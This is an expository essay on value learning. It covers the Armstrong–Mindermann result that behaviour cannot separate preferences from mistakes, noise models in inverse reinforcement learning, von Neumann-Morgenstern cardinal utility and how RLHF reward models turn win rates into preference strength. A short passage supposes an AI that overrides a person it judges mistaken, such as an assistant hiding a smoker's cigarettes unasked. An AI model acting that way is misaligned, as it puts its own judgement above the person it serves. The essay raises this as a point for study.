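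This uncertainty matters to anyone who acts on Maria's behalf. Regret is the difference between the return the best policy would have earned and the return the chosen policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which says that for any policy, some possible reward gives it a regret of at least half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward. Suppose Maria's friend can buy her cigarettes or not, and the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs if the friend buys them when she wants to quit or doesn't buy them when she wants to smoke. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever she wants, and no other policy has a lower worst case. The friend can't rule out a regret this large, but the result doesn't mean it will happen.

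### Why simplicity does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. K(π) is the complexity of the policy, and K(p, R) is the complexity of a planner and reward together.

Anyone who has a program for p and R can get π by applying one to the other, which takes only a few more lines of code. So for every pair that fits the behaviour,

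K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c,

where c is the length of those few lines. In the other direction, a short addition to a program for π produces any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs a reward that runs π and returns 1 if the action matches, plus a planner that searches for the highest number. Therefore

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c,

if we let c be large enough to cover these additions too. The degenerate pairs are within 2c of the simplest explanation there could be.

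A believable pair probably has to be longer. It must include how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour doesn't determine this information. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. To separate that influence from preference, an observer would have to quantify it for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's initial probability. If the believable pair for Maria were 100 bits longer than the greedy one, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

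As Armstrong and Mindermann say, this part of the argument is a conjecture, but their case doesn't depend entirely on it. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any believable pair and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only two minus signs longer. So the explanation that Maria wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to be ill but plans for the opposite of what she wants. We can't use simplicity to choose between them, even if the conjecture is false.

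### Objections to the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the believable account of Maria is the single character 0 and every other account takes millions of characters, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in such a language. They restrict it to languages in which negating a number, searching for a maximum and applying a planner to a reward all take little code. This restriction seems fair, since ordinary programming languages satisfy it. A language that could express human-like planners in short programs would have to contain a lot of information about human psychology, and whoever chose it would supply the assumption that the observer lacked.

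Another objection is that the class of planners is too broad. It contains every function from rewards to policies, including planners that search for the worst action, which nobody believes humans do. Admitting only psychologically realistic planners would remove the degenerate pairs, but that restriction would have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. Purely formal restrictions don't seem to be enough. Requiring a simple reward still admits the indifferent planner with its reward of 0, and requiring a simple planner still admits the greedy one. If the two had to be equally complex, one could meet the requirement by combining the indifferent planner in some situations with the greedy planner in others. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that similar constructions survive when complexity includes running time.

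Some cognitive scientists explain apparent biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. This explanation could supply a realistic class of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that deriving planners this way would be extremely hard in practice, and would assume that people's goals roughly amount to maximizing evolutionary fitness, which they do not.

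Evidence about how a person reaches decisions may do more to separate preferences from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Bob has been betting confidently and Alice, who has a very strong hand, calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but she uses a different algorithm to choose it, so an observer who could read the algorithm could tell the cases apart. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. The impossibility result therefore applies to behaviour, and leaves open what we could learn from studying the brain.

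The most natural reply is that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. When a guest puts salt in her coffee and grimaces, nobody concludes that she likes salty coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and because the result applies to human observers as much as to machines, they infer that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone.

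Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that the shared assumptions are true, but it may be enough for an observer who wants to describe people's preferences as they themselves would. The agreement is also incomplete, and people who agree about salt in coffee may well disagree about Maria. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people depart from expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

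### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumption for a belief about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply and that lets an observer prefer some pairs to others. Here are some that would decide Maria's case:

- What people say calmly about their aims is better evidence than what they do during a craving. On this assumption, she wants to quit.
- Actions that cost something are better evidence than words that cost nothing. On this assumption, she wants to smoke.
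- Giving much more weight to tonight than to next year is a mistake. If she does so when she smokes, her smoking tells us little about what she wants.
- A choice is a mistake if the person regrets it afterwards. The answer then depends on how she feels the next morning.

They compare their result with David Hume's claim that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. The comparison is loose, because what Maria wants is itself a fact about her. But some of these assumptions look like value judgements, especially the one about how much weight a person should give the present. Economists rely on similar judgements when they set aside some choices as errors in order to measure welfare.

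The more mistakes an AI system attributes to someone, the more reason it has to intervene. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can override a person's behaviour. If the person plans imperfectly for the reward the system thinks they have, the system gets more of that reward by taking control. An assistant that treats Maria's smoking as a preference will keep her supplied with cigarettes, while one that treats it as a mistake may hide them, whether or not she asked it to.

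### Assuming that mistakes are random

The Bradley-Terry model assumes noisy rationality, which treats people's errors as random. This assumption is also normative and powerful. Under it, Maria would be equally likely to smoke or abstain if her reward were 0 for everything, so the account that she is indifferent fails. Requiring the noise scale β to be positive excludes anyone who aims at the worst option.

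It also determines much more than an order. Lang and colleagues set out a result by Joar Skalse and colleagues that if evaluators see everything that happened and compare every possible pair of runs, the probabilities of their choices determine the return of each run up to an additive constant. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return because the logistic function σ never gives two different inputs the same output. If β is known to be 1, a run that wins 73% of its comparisons with a second run has a return 1 higher. If the second run wins 88% of its comparisons with a third, its return is 2 higher than the third's. The first run's return must then be 3 higher than the third's, and the first should win about 95% of their comparisons. Different rewards for individual steps can add up to the same returns, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

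Assuming noisy rationality gives wrong answers when errors are systematic. Suppose abstaining is worth 1 more to Maria than smoking. If her errors were random and β were 1, she would smoke on 27% of evenings, and an observer who assumed noisy rationality would correctly infer a gap of 1 in favour of abstaining. Now add a craving that affects her choice as if smoking were worth an extra 3.2. She smokes on 90% of evenings, and the observer infers that smoking is worth 2.2 more to her than abstaining. Watching her for another year would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. In the same way, a reward model learns any bias that most labellers share as though it were something they wanted.

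Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how the assumption of noisy rationality can be wrong without misleading the observer. An observer who makes this assumption will still identify the best policy if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states the same condition. If Maria wants to quit smoking, she meets it when she smokes on 40% of evenings, but not when she smokes on 90%. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the value of β. An error in β only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

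The older assumption that people behave optimally does worse. Skalse and Abate prove that it is not robust to any kind of error, and that even when people do behave optimally, their choices reveal only which policies are best, not how the others rank, except in trivial environments.

### Small errors in the model

One might hope that a nearly correct model of a person would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate show that this can fail badly if the observer has the person's discount factor even slightly wrong. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

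γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so behaviour stays the same and the observer can't tell whether they are there. But they cancel only for that value of γ. If the true discount factor is δ, an extra (γ − δ)Φ(s′) remains for each move. Suppose the observer assumes 0.90, the truth is 0.89, and Φ is 1,000 in some state. Each visit to that state then appears to be worth an extra 10, which could swamp everything the person cares about.

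Errors about the outcomes of actions have a similar effect. Suppose the observer thinks an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 5 for each have the same average as 1,000 for X and −990 for Y, so they predict the same behaviour. But if the true probability of X is 51%, the averages are 5 and 24.9. For the same reason, a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another, even if the model of the person is perfect.

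These theorems show that, in the worst case, an algorithm could return a reward with enormous hidden terms. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards might seldom do so. Skalse and Abate say that their definition of error is strict. They also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors, but they add that the proof relies on people being almost indifferent to everything, which is unlikely. Experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2021 were more encouraging. Wrong models of behaviour produced large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

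The discount factor is still a serious practical problem, because much psychological research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate. Someone who discounts hyperbolically minds waiting from today to tomorrow much more than waiting one extra day next month. They might sincerely plan to quit next month and change their mind when the month comes. Owain Evans and colleagues built this pattern into IRL in the 2010s and inferred people's biases and preferences together. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of ambiguity to people who discount this way.

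### Learning the mistakes from data

Building in biases one at a time is slow, and psychologists have described hundreds of them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network whose structure resembles a planning algorithm. Each of their two methods added an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had called for. One used tasks with known rewards, so that the network could learn how the person planned before it inferred rewards elsewhere. The other started the network close to noisy rationality and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, the team concluded that the approach faced significant practical difficulties.

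A recent paper, *Supervised Reward Inference*, trains a model to infer reward directly from behaviour, however poor, without a separate planner. This could work well where someone can supply correct examples, such as in a game whose players have been told their goals. For smokers, someone would first have to label each example with what the smoker really wants, so the normative assumption would be in the labels.

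*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes up Amin and Singh's idea of choosing environments, aiming to find rewards that also hold in new ones. This reduces the ambiguity that comes from observing too little, but it still requires a model of how the person's behaviour relates to their reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if that model is wrong, the calculation still has a definite answer, but it may not be the person's reward. Developers therefore can't treat a definite answer as evidence that the model was right.

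An observer can also see mistakes where there were none. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records, such as hospital data, that may omit things the doctor could see at the time. A doctor who withholds a standard drug because the patient looks frail will seem to have erred if the record doesn't mention frailty. The record is missing something the doctor saw, whereas evaluators in RLHF can misjudge an AI system because they see too little of what it did. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If a small and medically plausible change is enough, missing information is a reasonable explanation. The calculation can't show that the doctor had that information, since a doctor who made a real mistake could leave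 the same record.

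## Cardinal utility: what choices between lotteries add

Even if Maria's friend knew for certain that she would rather quit than smoke, the friend would not know how strongly she prefers it. Many economists in the early twentieth century thought that nobody could find out. Their view, ordinalism, rests on this argument:

1. Choices among sure options fix only an order of preference.
2. Nobody can verify a claim about preferences that choices do not fix.
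3. Therefore nobody can verify a claim about strength of preference.

Vilfredo Pareto, who did most to start the movement, granted in his *Manual* of 1909 that a consumer might know which of two changes, from basket x to w or from z to y, satisfies them more (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016, *Choice-based cardinal utility*). He set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics needs only people's relative valuations, and two years later John Hicks and Roy Allen showed how to build a theory of demand on rankings alone. When Oskar Lange tried to revive Pareto's comparisons of changes, Allen answered in 1935 that no act of choice could express them, and that only introspection or asking other people about their experiences could support them.

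Choices among sure options fix an order, and that order also settles some comparisons of preference strength. If Ann ranks reply A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C must be at least as large as her preference for A over B, because the gap from A to C contains the gap from A to B. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) works out how far this reasoning goes. With four options a, b, c and d, the order determines whether a beats b by more than c beats d in 16 of the 24 possible rankings, counting a change for the worse as a negative gap. In the other eight, the two gaps lie side by side or partly overlap, and the order doesn't determine which is larger. Ann's ranking therefore doesn't show whether the step from C to B matters more to her than the step from B to A.

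### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got further by widening the set of options. Their theory covers lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability, and it assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

- Continuity: if the person prefers lottery P to Q and Q to R, some probability p makes them indifferent between Q and a gamble that gives P with probability p and R otherwise.
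- Independence: if they prefer P to Q, they also prefer a gamble between P and any third lottery R to a gamble between Q and R at the same odds.

By the theorem, anyone who satisfies these axioms has a utility function u on outcomes and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities. Any other function that represents their preferences in this way differs from u only in its unit and zero point.

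The proof shows how to measure u. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting x for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That probability is u(x). Economists call this procedure the standard gamble, and Amin and Singh used the same idea to measure an agent's rewards. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery is equivalent to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers lotteries for which this chance is higher.

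Suppose two people, Sam and Clara, could each have an annual income of £10,000, £40,000 or £90,000, and both prefer more money to less. Sam's utility is the square root of his income, and Clara's is the natural logarithm of hers.

| | Sam (square root) | Clara (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of £10,000 | 100 | 9.21 |
| Utility of £40,000 | 200 | 10.60 |
| Utility of £90,000 | 300 | 11.41 |
| Chance of £90,000 that makes the gamble equal to a sure £40,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

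Sam and Clara make the same choices among sure incomes, so an observer who saw only those choices could not tell them apart. But when offered a gamble that pays £90,000 with a probability of 0.55 and £10,000 otherwise, Sam takes it and Clara keeps her £40,000. Once we know that Clara is indifferent between the gamble and £40,000 when the probability of winning is 0.63, we can predict choices we haven't seen. An even chance of £40,000 or £90,000 should be worth as much to her as a gamble between £10,000 and £90,000 with a probability of winning of 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.82.

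The figures in the last row don't depend on the scale. If we replace u with v = αu + γ, then

(v(x) − v(y)) / (v(z) − v(w)) = (u(x) − u(y)) / (u(z) − u(w)),

because γ cancels within each difference and α cancels in the ratio. Whatever unit and zero we pick, £40,000 lies halfway between the extremes for Sam and 63% of the way up for Clara. Equivalently, the step from £10,000 to £40,000 is as large as the step from £40,000 to £90,000 for Sam, and about 1.7 times as large for Clara.

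These ratios depend on describing people as maximising expected utility. Clara's choices would fit equally well if her utility were simply her income and she ranked gambles by the geometric mean of what they pay, which low amounts pull down more than they do an ordinary average. On this description, £40,000 is only 37.5% of the way in utility from £10,000 to £90,000, yet she makes the same choices. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call VNM utility "relatively" cardinal, meaning that the theorem fixes it up to unit and zero only once someone has chosen the expected-utility format.

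### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Does Clara really care 1.7 times as much about the first step? It's easy to think so. Suppose she prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and rearranging gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Many economists in the 1940s and 1950s took the second line to show that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z.

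In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that the axioms cover only how a person ranks lotteries. Rearranging a formula based on those axioms can't add information about strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin agree and conclude that without further axioms, differences in VNM utility describe only attitudes to risk.

In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two kinds of cardinal utility. Earlier economists had thought of utility as something a person could compare by introspection, while von Neumann and Morgenstern offered numbers that predict choices between gambles. The two sets of numbers could differ for the same person. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal form of their utility had any normative significance, and Leonard Savage warned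 in 1954 against confusing it with the older notion of utility in riskless situations.

Clara's case shows how the two could come apart. Suppose both steps in income matter equally to her, so that her strength of preference follows the square root, like Sam's utility. Suppose she is also cautious, and treats a gamble as worse than the average of what its outcomes mean to her. Since

ln(x) = 2 ln(√x),

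we can write her VNM utility as a cautious function, 2 ln(s), applied to a strength of preference s = √x. Or we can say that her strength of preference is logarithmic and she has no special caution. Her choices between gambles reveal only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty when they tried to split behaviour into a planner and a reward.

Defenders of the simpler reading argue that a full description of the outcomes leaves nothing for this extra caution to explain. If Clara fears ending up with £10,000, that seems to be a fact about how bad £10,000 is for her. If she dislikes the suspense, then suspense is part of what she gets from the gamble, and the description of the outcomes should include it.

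This reply has some force, but it makes the scale harder to measure. If £40,000 for certain and £40,000 won in a gamble are different outcomes, the standard gamble no longer measures the value of either one on its own. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes worried about this in the 1950s and excluded sure options from their comparisons, in case people had feelings about gambling itself. The reply also doesn't cover every kind of caution. Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, argues that the value of a chance of some good need not be proportional to the value of the good. If chances have diminishing marginal utility, going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. Someone could value chances this way and still value every outcome exactly as Sam does.

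Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for VNM utility and strength of preference to coincide in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*. For something that varies smoothly, like income, one condition is that whenever a person judges y to be halfway between x and z, they are indifferent between y for sure and an even chance of x or z. Sam would pass this test if he judged £40,000 to be halfway between £10,000 and £90,000. Clara would fail if she made the same judgement, because an even chance of £10,000 or £90,000 is worth only £30,000 to her. But the test requires knowing what a person judges to be halfway, and choices between gambles can't reveal that.

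Economists have yet to agree on whether the utility function corresponds to an actual mental entity, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023).

### How people choose between gambles

The theorem applies only to people who satisfy its axioms, and many do not. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in *Prospect Theory* (1979), participants considered two hypothetical choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

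| Choice | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| First | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The second choice is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, as if the participant had a 75% chance of getting nothing and otherwise received the option they picked. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain 3,000 implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), while taking the 20% chance of 4,000 implies u(3,000) < 0.8 u(4,000). No utility function satisfies both, so the standard gamble cannot recover a single utility for 3,000 from people who choose as the majority did.

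Some people stand by such choices after careful thought. *Between Worlds*, by Moscati and Zappia, recounts how Ellsberg designed choices with uncertain outcomes in which several reasonable people deliberately violated Savage's version of the theory. An observer who treats these choices as mistakes and tries to correct them is making a normative assumption, as Maria's friend would be in treating her smoking as an error.

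Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people respond to a chance as if it were larger or smaller than it is. In 1992 they estimated that their typical participant gave an even chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42 instead of 0.50. Suppose that Ravi has Sam's square-root utility and this weighting, and that an observer who assumes expected utility tries to measure his utility with coin tosses:

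- Ravi values a toss between £10,000 and £90,000 at £33,900, so the observer marks £33,900 as halfway.
- He values a toss between £10,000 and £33,900 at £18,300, which becomes the quarter mark.
- He values a toss between £33,900 and £90,000 at £54,200, which becomes the three-quarter mark.

A coin toss between the quarter and three-quarter marks should also be worth £33,900, but Ravi values it at about £31,100. The observer therefore gets two different incomes for the halfway mark, even though Ravi made no random errors and his tastes never changed.

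Real measurements show inconsistencies too. An experimenter can fix the odds of a lottery and ask what sure amount is equally good, or fix the sure amount and ask what odds would make the lottery equally good. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question, using each person's first answer to construct the second question. If Clara says that a 63% chance of £90,000 is worth a sure £40,000, she should later answer 63% when asked what chance of £90,000 is worth a sure £40,000. Participants' answers did not match in this way, so the utilities inferred from them depended on the form of the question.

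It is hard to find even an event that people treat as having a probability of one half. Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel needed an event that people were equally happy to bet on or against. Some participants seemed to favour heads over tails, or odd numbers over even ones, so the experimenters made a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They then measured utilities for gains and losses of a few cents. Baccelli and Mongin report that the results were inconclusive as a test of expected utility, as Suppes later recognised. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, describes how confidence in such measurements in the 1950s gave way to scepticism from the mid-1970s.

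### Other routes to a cardinal scale

An observer can also get a cardinal scale without gambles, by asking people directly whether they prefer w to x by more than they prefer y to z. Franz Alt proved in 1936 that if someone's answers satisfy suitable axioms, there is a utility function whose differences are in the same order as the person's preference differences. One axiom requires these differences, or steps, to add up. If the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from d to e, and the step from b to c is at least as large as the step from e to f, then the step from a to c must be at least as large as the step from d to f. Paul Samuelson called this restriction arbitrary in 1938. Baccelli replies that it holds for the comparisons of steps that a ranking of the options already settles. Direct judgements add completeness, meaning an answer about every pair of steps. People may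 answer carelessly, but an observer can use the axioms to check their answers against one another.

Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested in 1955 that choices could show how differences in preference compare. They imagined a housewife who has a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she makes the first trade, she apparently prefers the waffle iron to the toaster by more than she prefers the blender to the waxer. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the most promising way to infer preference differences from choices, because the axioms are directly about those differences. When both trades would leave her worse off, an experimenter would have to force her to make one. Baccelli and Mongin answer that experiments often put people in artificial situations, and that the experimenter could instead offer the reverse trades and infer the original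 comparison from her choice. In 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had used such trades.

The proposal also has a weakness that more data would not fix. The housewife is choosing between two pairs of appliances, either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender. Her choice shows how the two steps compare only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what else she owns. Suppes and Winet's other suggestions, which use the money or work a person would give for each exchange, need a similar assumption.

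Economists call this additive separability, and it can provide a scale by itself. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that it follows from conditions on a person's ranking when there are at least three goods or periods. The main condition is that the person's ranking of what they get in some periods never depends on what they get in the others. Their overall utility is then a sum with one term for each period, and the terms are fixed except for a common unit and a separate zero for each.

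Suppose Clara satisfies this condition, spends each year's income in that year, and gives every year equal weight. With her income in other years unchanged, she is indifferent between £10,000 one year and £90,000 the next, and £40,000 in both. So u(10,000) + u(90,000) = 2u(40,000), which puts £40,000 halfway in utility between £10,000 and £90,000 and fits Sam's square root. But she is also indifferent between £30,000 for certain and a coin toss between £10,000 and £90,000. This puts £30,000 halfway, which fits the logarithm instead.

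Separability over time is doubtful because people get used to things. An income of £40,000 may feel like poverty after a year on £90,000. Also, any increasing function of the sum of Clara's yearly utilities ranks the options in the same way as the sum, so this scale too is cardinal only relative to a format, in this case adding up yearly utilities.

Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues found disagreements like Clara's when they measured utility with both gambles and delayed payments in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (2013). Utility was more curved for gambles than for delayed payments, and a person's utility measured with one did not predict their utility measured with the other. Correcting for the way people weight probabilities can remove some inconsistencies, but it requires a more complicated theory than expected utility.

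One response is to use each scale for its own purpose. An insurer needs to know how Clara chooses between gambles, and a pension adviser needs to know how she trades one year's income for another's. In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model with one parameter for aversion to risk and another for willingness to shift consumption over time, so the two don't have to match. But we can't learn from either parameter which scale measures how strongly Clara prefers one income to another.

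There may be no single correct way to measure strength of preference. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the example of movers who have to carry cubic packages through doorways. They all agree on which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the surface area or twice the volume. Their earlier use of "big" doesn't settle which, so the best they can do is pick one meaning and stick to it. Greaves offers this as an account of "well-being", but "strength of preference" could be indeterminate in the same way. Choosing the VNM scale would then make a vague idea precise, and the objection that it misses the true strength of preference would fail because no one scale was correct to begin with.

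We can still compare some preference differences without choosing a scale. Baccelli describes these differences with a set of utility functions, and counts one difference as at least as large as another only if this is true under every function in the set. If we keep both of Clara's scales, we can say that the step from £10,000 to £40,000 matters at least as much to her as the step from £40,000 to £90,000, because this is true on both. But the ratio of the first difference to the second is 1 on one scale and 1.7 on the other.

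### Which premise fails

Choices between gambles, and between incomes over several years, can reveal far more than how someone ranks the options. The premise about sure options is therefore roughly true of single outcomes but has little bearing on choices in general. An ordinalist can accept this and still deny that anyone has verified strength of preference, since each method needs an assumption that the choices don't establish. The method based on gambles assumes that an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of their values, and the one based on incomes over time assumes that the value of the whole stream is the sum of the values of each year's income.

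This defence assumes that nobody can verify what choices do not determine, which is too strict a standard. It would rule out preference orders as well. Choices determine an order only if we assume that people choose what they prefer, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot support that assumption. Other sciences don't meet the standard either. Greaves points out that Newtonian mechanics provides no way to measure mass without using other theoretical notions, such as force. Physicists test the theory as a whole, and economists can do the same by using a few of Clara's answers to predict her others.

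If a person's choices between gambles roughly satisfy the axioms, an observer can recover their VNM utility, including ratios of utility differences, and test it on new gambles. The observer can treat those ratios as strengths of preference with some confidence if direct judgements and choices over time give similar ratios. Where the methods disagree, as with Clara, the evidence supports a range of ratios, and anyone who reports 1.7 is assuming she has no special caution about risk.

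## Strength of preference from choice frequencies, money and response times

To estimate how much better one chatbot reply is than another, AI developers usually look at how often people pick it. They seldom offer people lotteries over replies. Some researchers have tried other evidence, such as how much money people would pay for the better reply or how long they take to choose.

### What a win rate measures

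Turned round, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in utility between two options:

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons that a wins. With β at 1, the differences are roughly these:

| Share of comparisons won | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

A win rate of 95% therefore implies a preference about three times as strong as a win rate of 73%. One unit is the difference at which a person picks the better option about 2.7 times as often as the worse one, so its size depends on how randomly that person chooses. A careless person needs a stronger preference than a careful one to reach 73%, but the formula gives both a difference of 1.

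The same problem can arise within one person. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that random noise disturbs how good each option seems at the moment of choice, and that the person picks whichever seems better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary from prompt to prompt:

P(a over b) = σ((r(a) − r(b)) / q),

where q is the amount of noise for that prompt. As with β, no amount of choice data can separate q from the reward difference. Suppose Ann picks the better reply 73% of the time both when she asks for a poem and when she asks about her medication. The standard model gives both pairs a difference of 1. But if Ann, who is no doctor, judges medical answers five times as erratically as poems, her preference between the medical answers is five times as strong.

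The inferred strength of preference also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. A developer could assume normal noise instead of the logistic noise in Bradley-Terry, and *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) notes that the two models behave very similarly once their scales are matched. However, their estimates differ when one option is almost always chosen. If a 73% win rate corresponds to a difference of one unit in both models, a 99.9% win rate implies a difference of 6.9 units under Bradley-Terry and 5.0 with normal noise.

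*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) also shows that when some choices are nearly certain, small errors in their probabilities can greatly change the model's other predictions. Suppose replies A and B each beat C 99% of the time. The model then predicts that A will beat B half the time. If A's win rate against C is really 98%, that prediction falls to 33%, and if it is 99.9%, the prediction rises to 91%.

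### Two mistakes with the same win rate

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that win rates can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. They imagine two pairs of replies. In one pair, the replies are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the other, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would pick the better reply nearly every time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

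Under the model, win rates that look equal can correspond to very different strengths of preference, but nobody could measure this in practice. If the reply without the spelling error wins 99.9% of the time and the accurate medical answer wins 99.9999%, the differences in utility are 6.9 and 13.8. But if a hundred people all pick the same reply, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and a true difference of only 5 would produce the same unanimous result about half the time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove for a simple class of reward functions that errors in estimates from choices alone grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

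The defence might fail even with better measurement. When two replies differ only in a spelling error, readers have nothing else to weigh, so even a slight preference leads to the same choice almost every time. A model with a single β for all pairs wrongly attributes this consistency to a strong preference. The better reply may even win less often in the medical pair, since many readers would not recognise the dangerous advice.

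### One label per pair

Developers rarely have a win rate for any particular pair of replies. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention as one person giving one judgement per pair. A single label shows which reply won, but not how often it would win if the comparison were repeated.

The reward model estimates differences in score by generalising from pairs that it treats as alike. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one reply has a typing error, each pair has one label, and labellers chose the reply without the error in 950 of them. A network that detects typing errors will learn to score clean replies about 3 points higher. If it treats "50 mg" in place of "5 mg" as another typing error, it will also deduct about 3 points for a dangerous dose. If labellers had chosen the clean reply in all 1,000 pairs, the best-fitting difference would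 be infinite, so the learned difference would depend on when the developer stopped training.

In such data, a 95% win rate may also mean that 5% of people prefer the other reply, and not that anyone chose at random. Padmakumar and colleagues make deliberate use of disagreement. They had a language model, Llama-3 70B, judge each training pair ten times, to imitate a group of people. A five-five split gave the pair a margin of 0 and a unanimous verdict gave it a margin of 1. They then changed the training penalty to

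−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m is the margin, which pushes the scores further apart when the judgements agree.

To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs of replies and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the margin as a cardinal measure of how strongly the group prefers one reply. But the test only shows that the scores got better at predicting how opinion divides. Treating agreement as strength assumes that the most widely shared preferences are also the strongest, yet everybody may agree that a reply with a spelling error is worse while thinking it only slightly worse.

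### Why comparisons within a prompt are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can pick the best available model for every possible developer preference if its only data are comparisons showing which of two replies to the same prompt is better. They assume that the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A model's value is then the sum, across prompts, of the average reward of its replies to each prompt.

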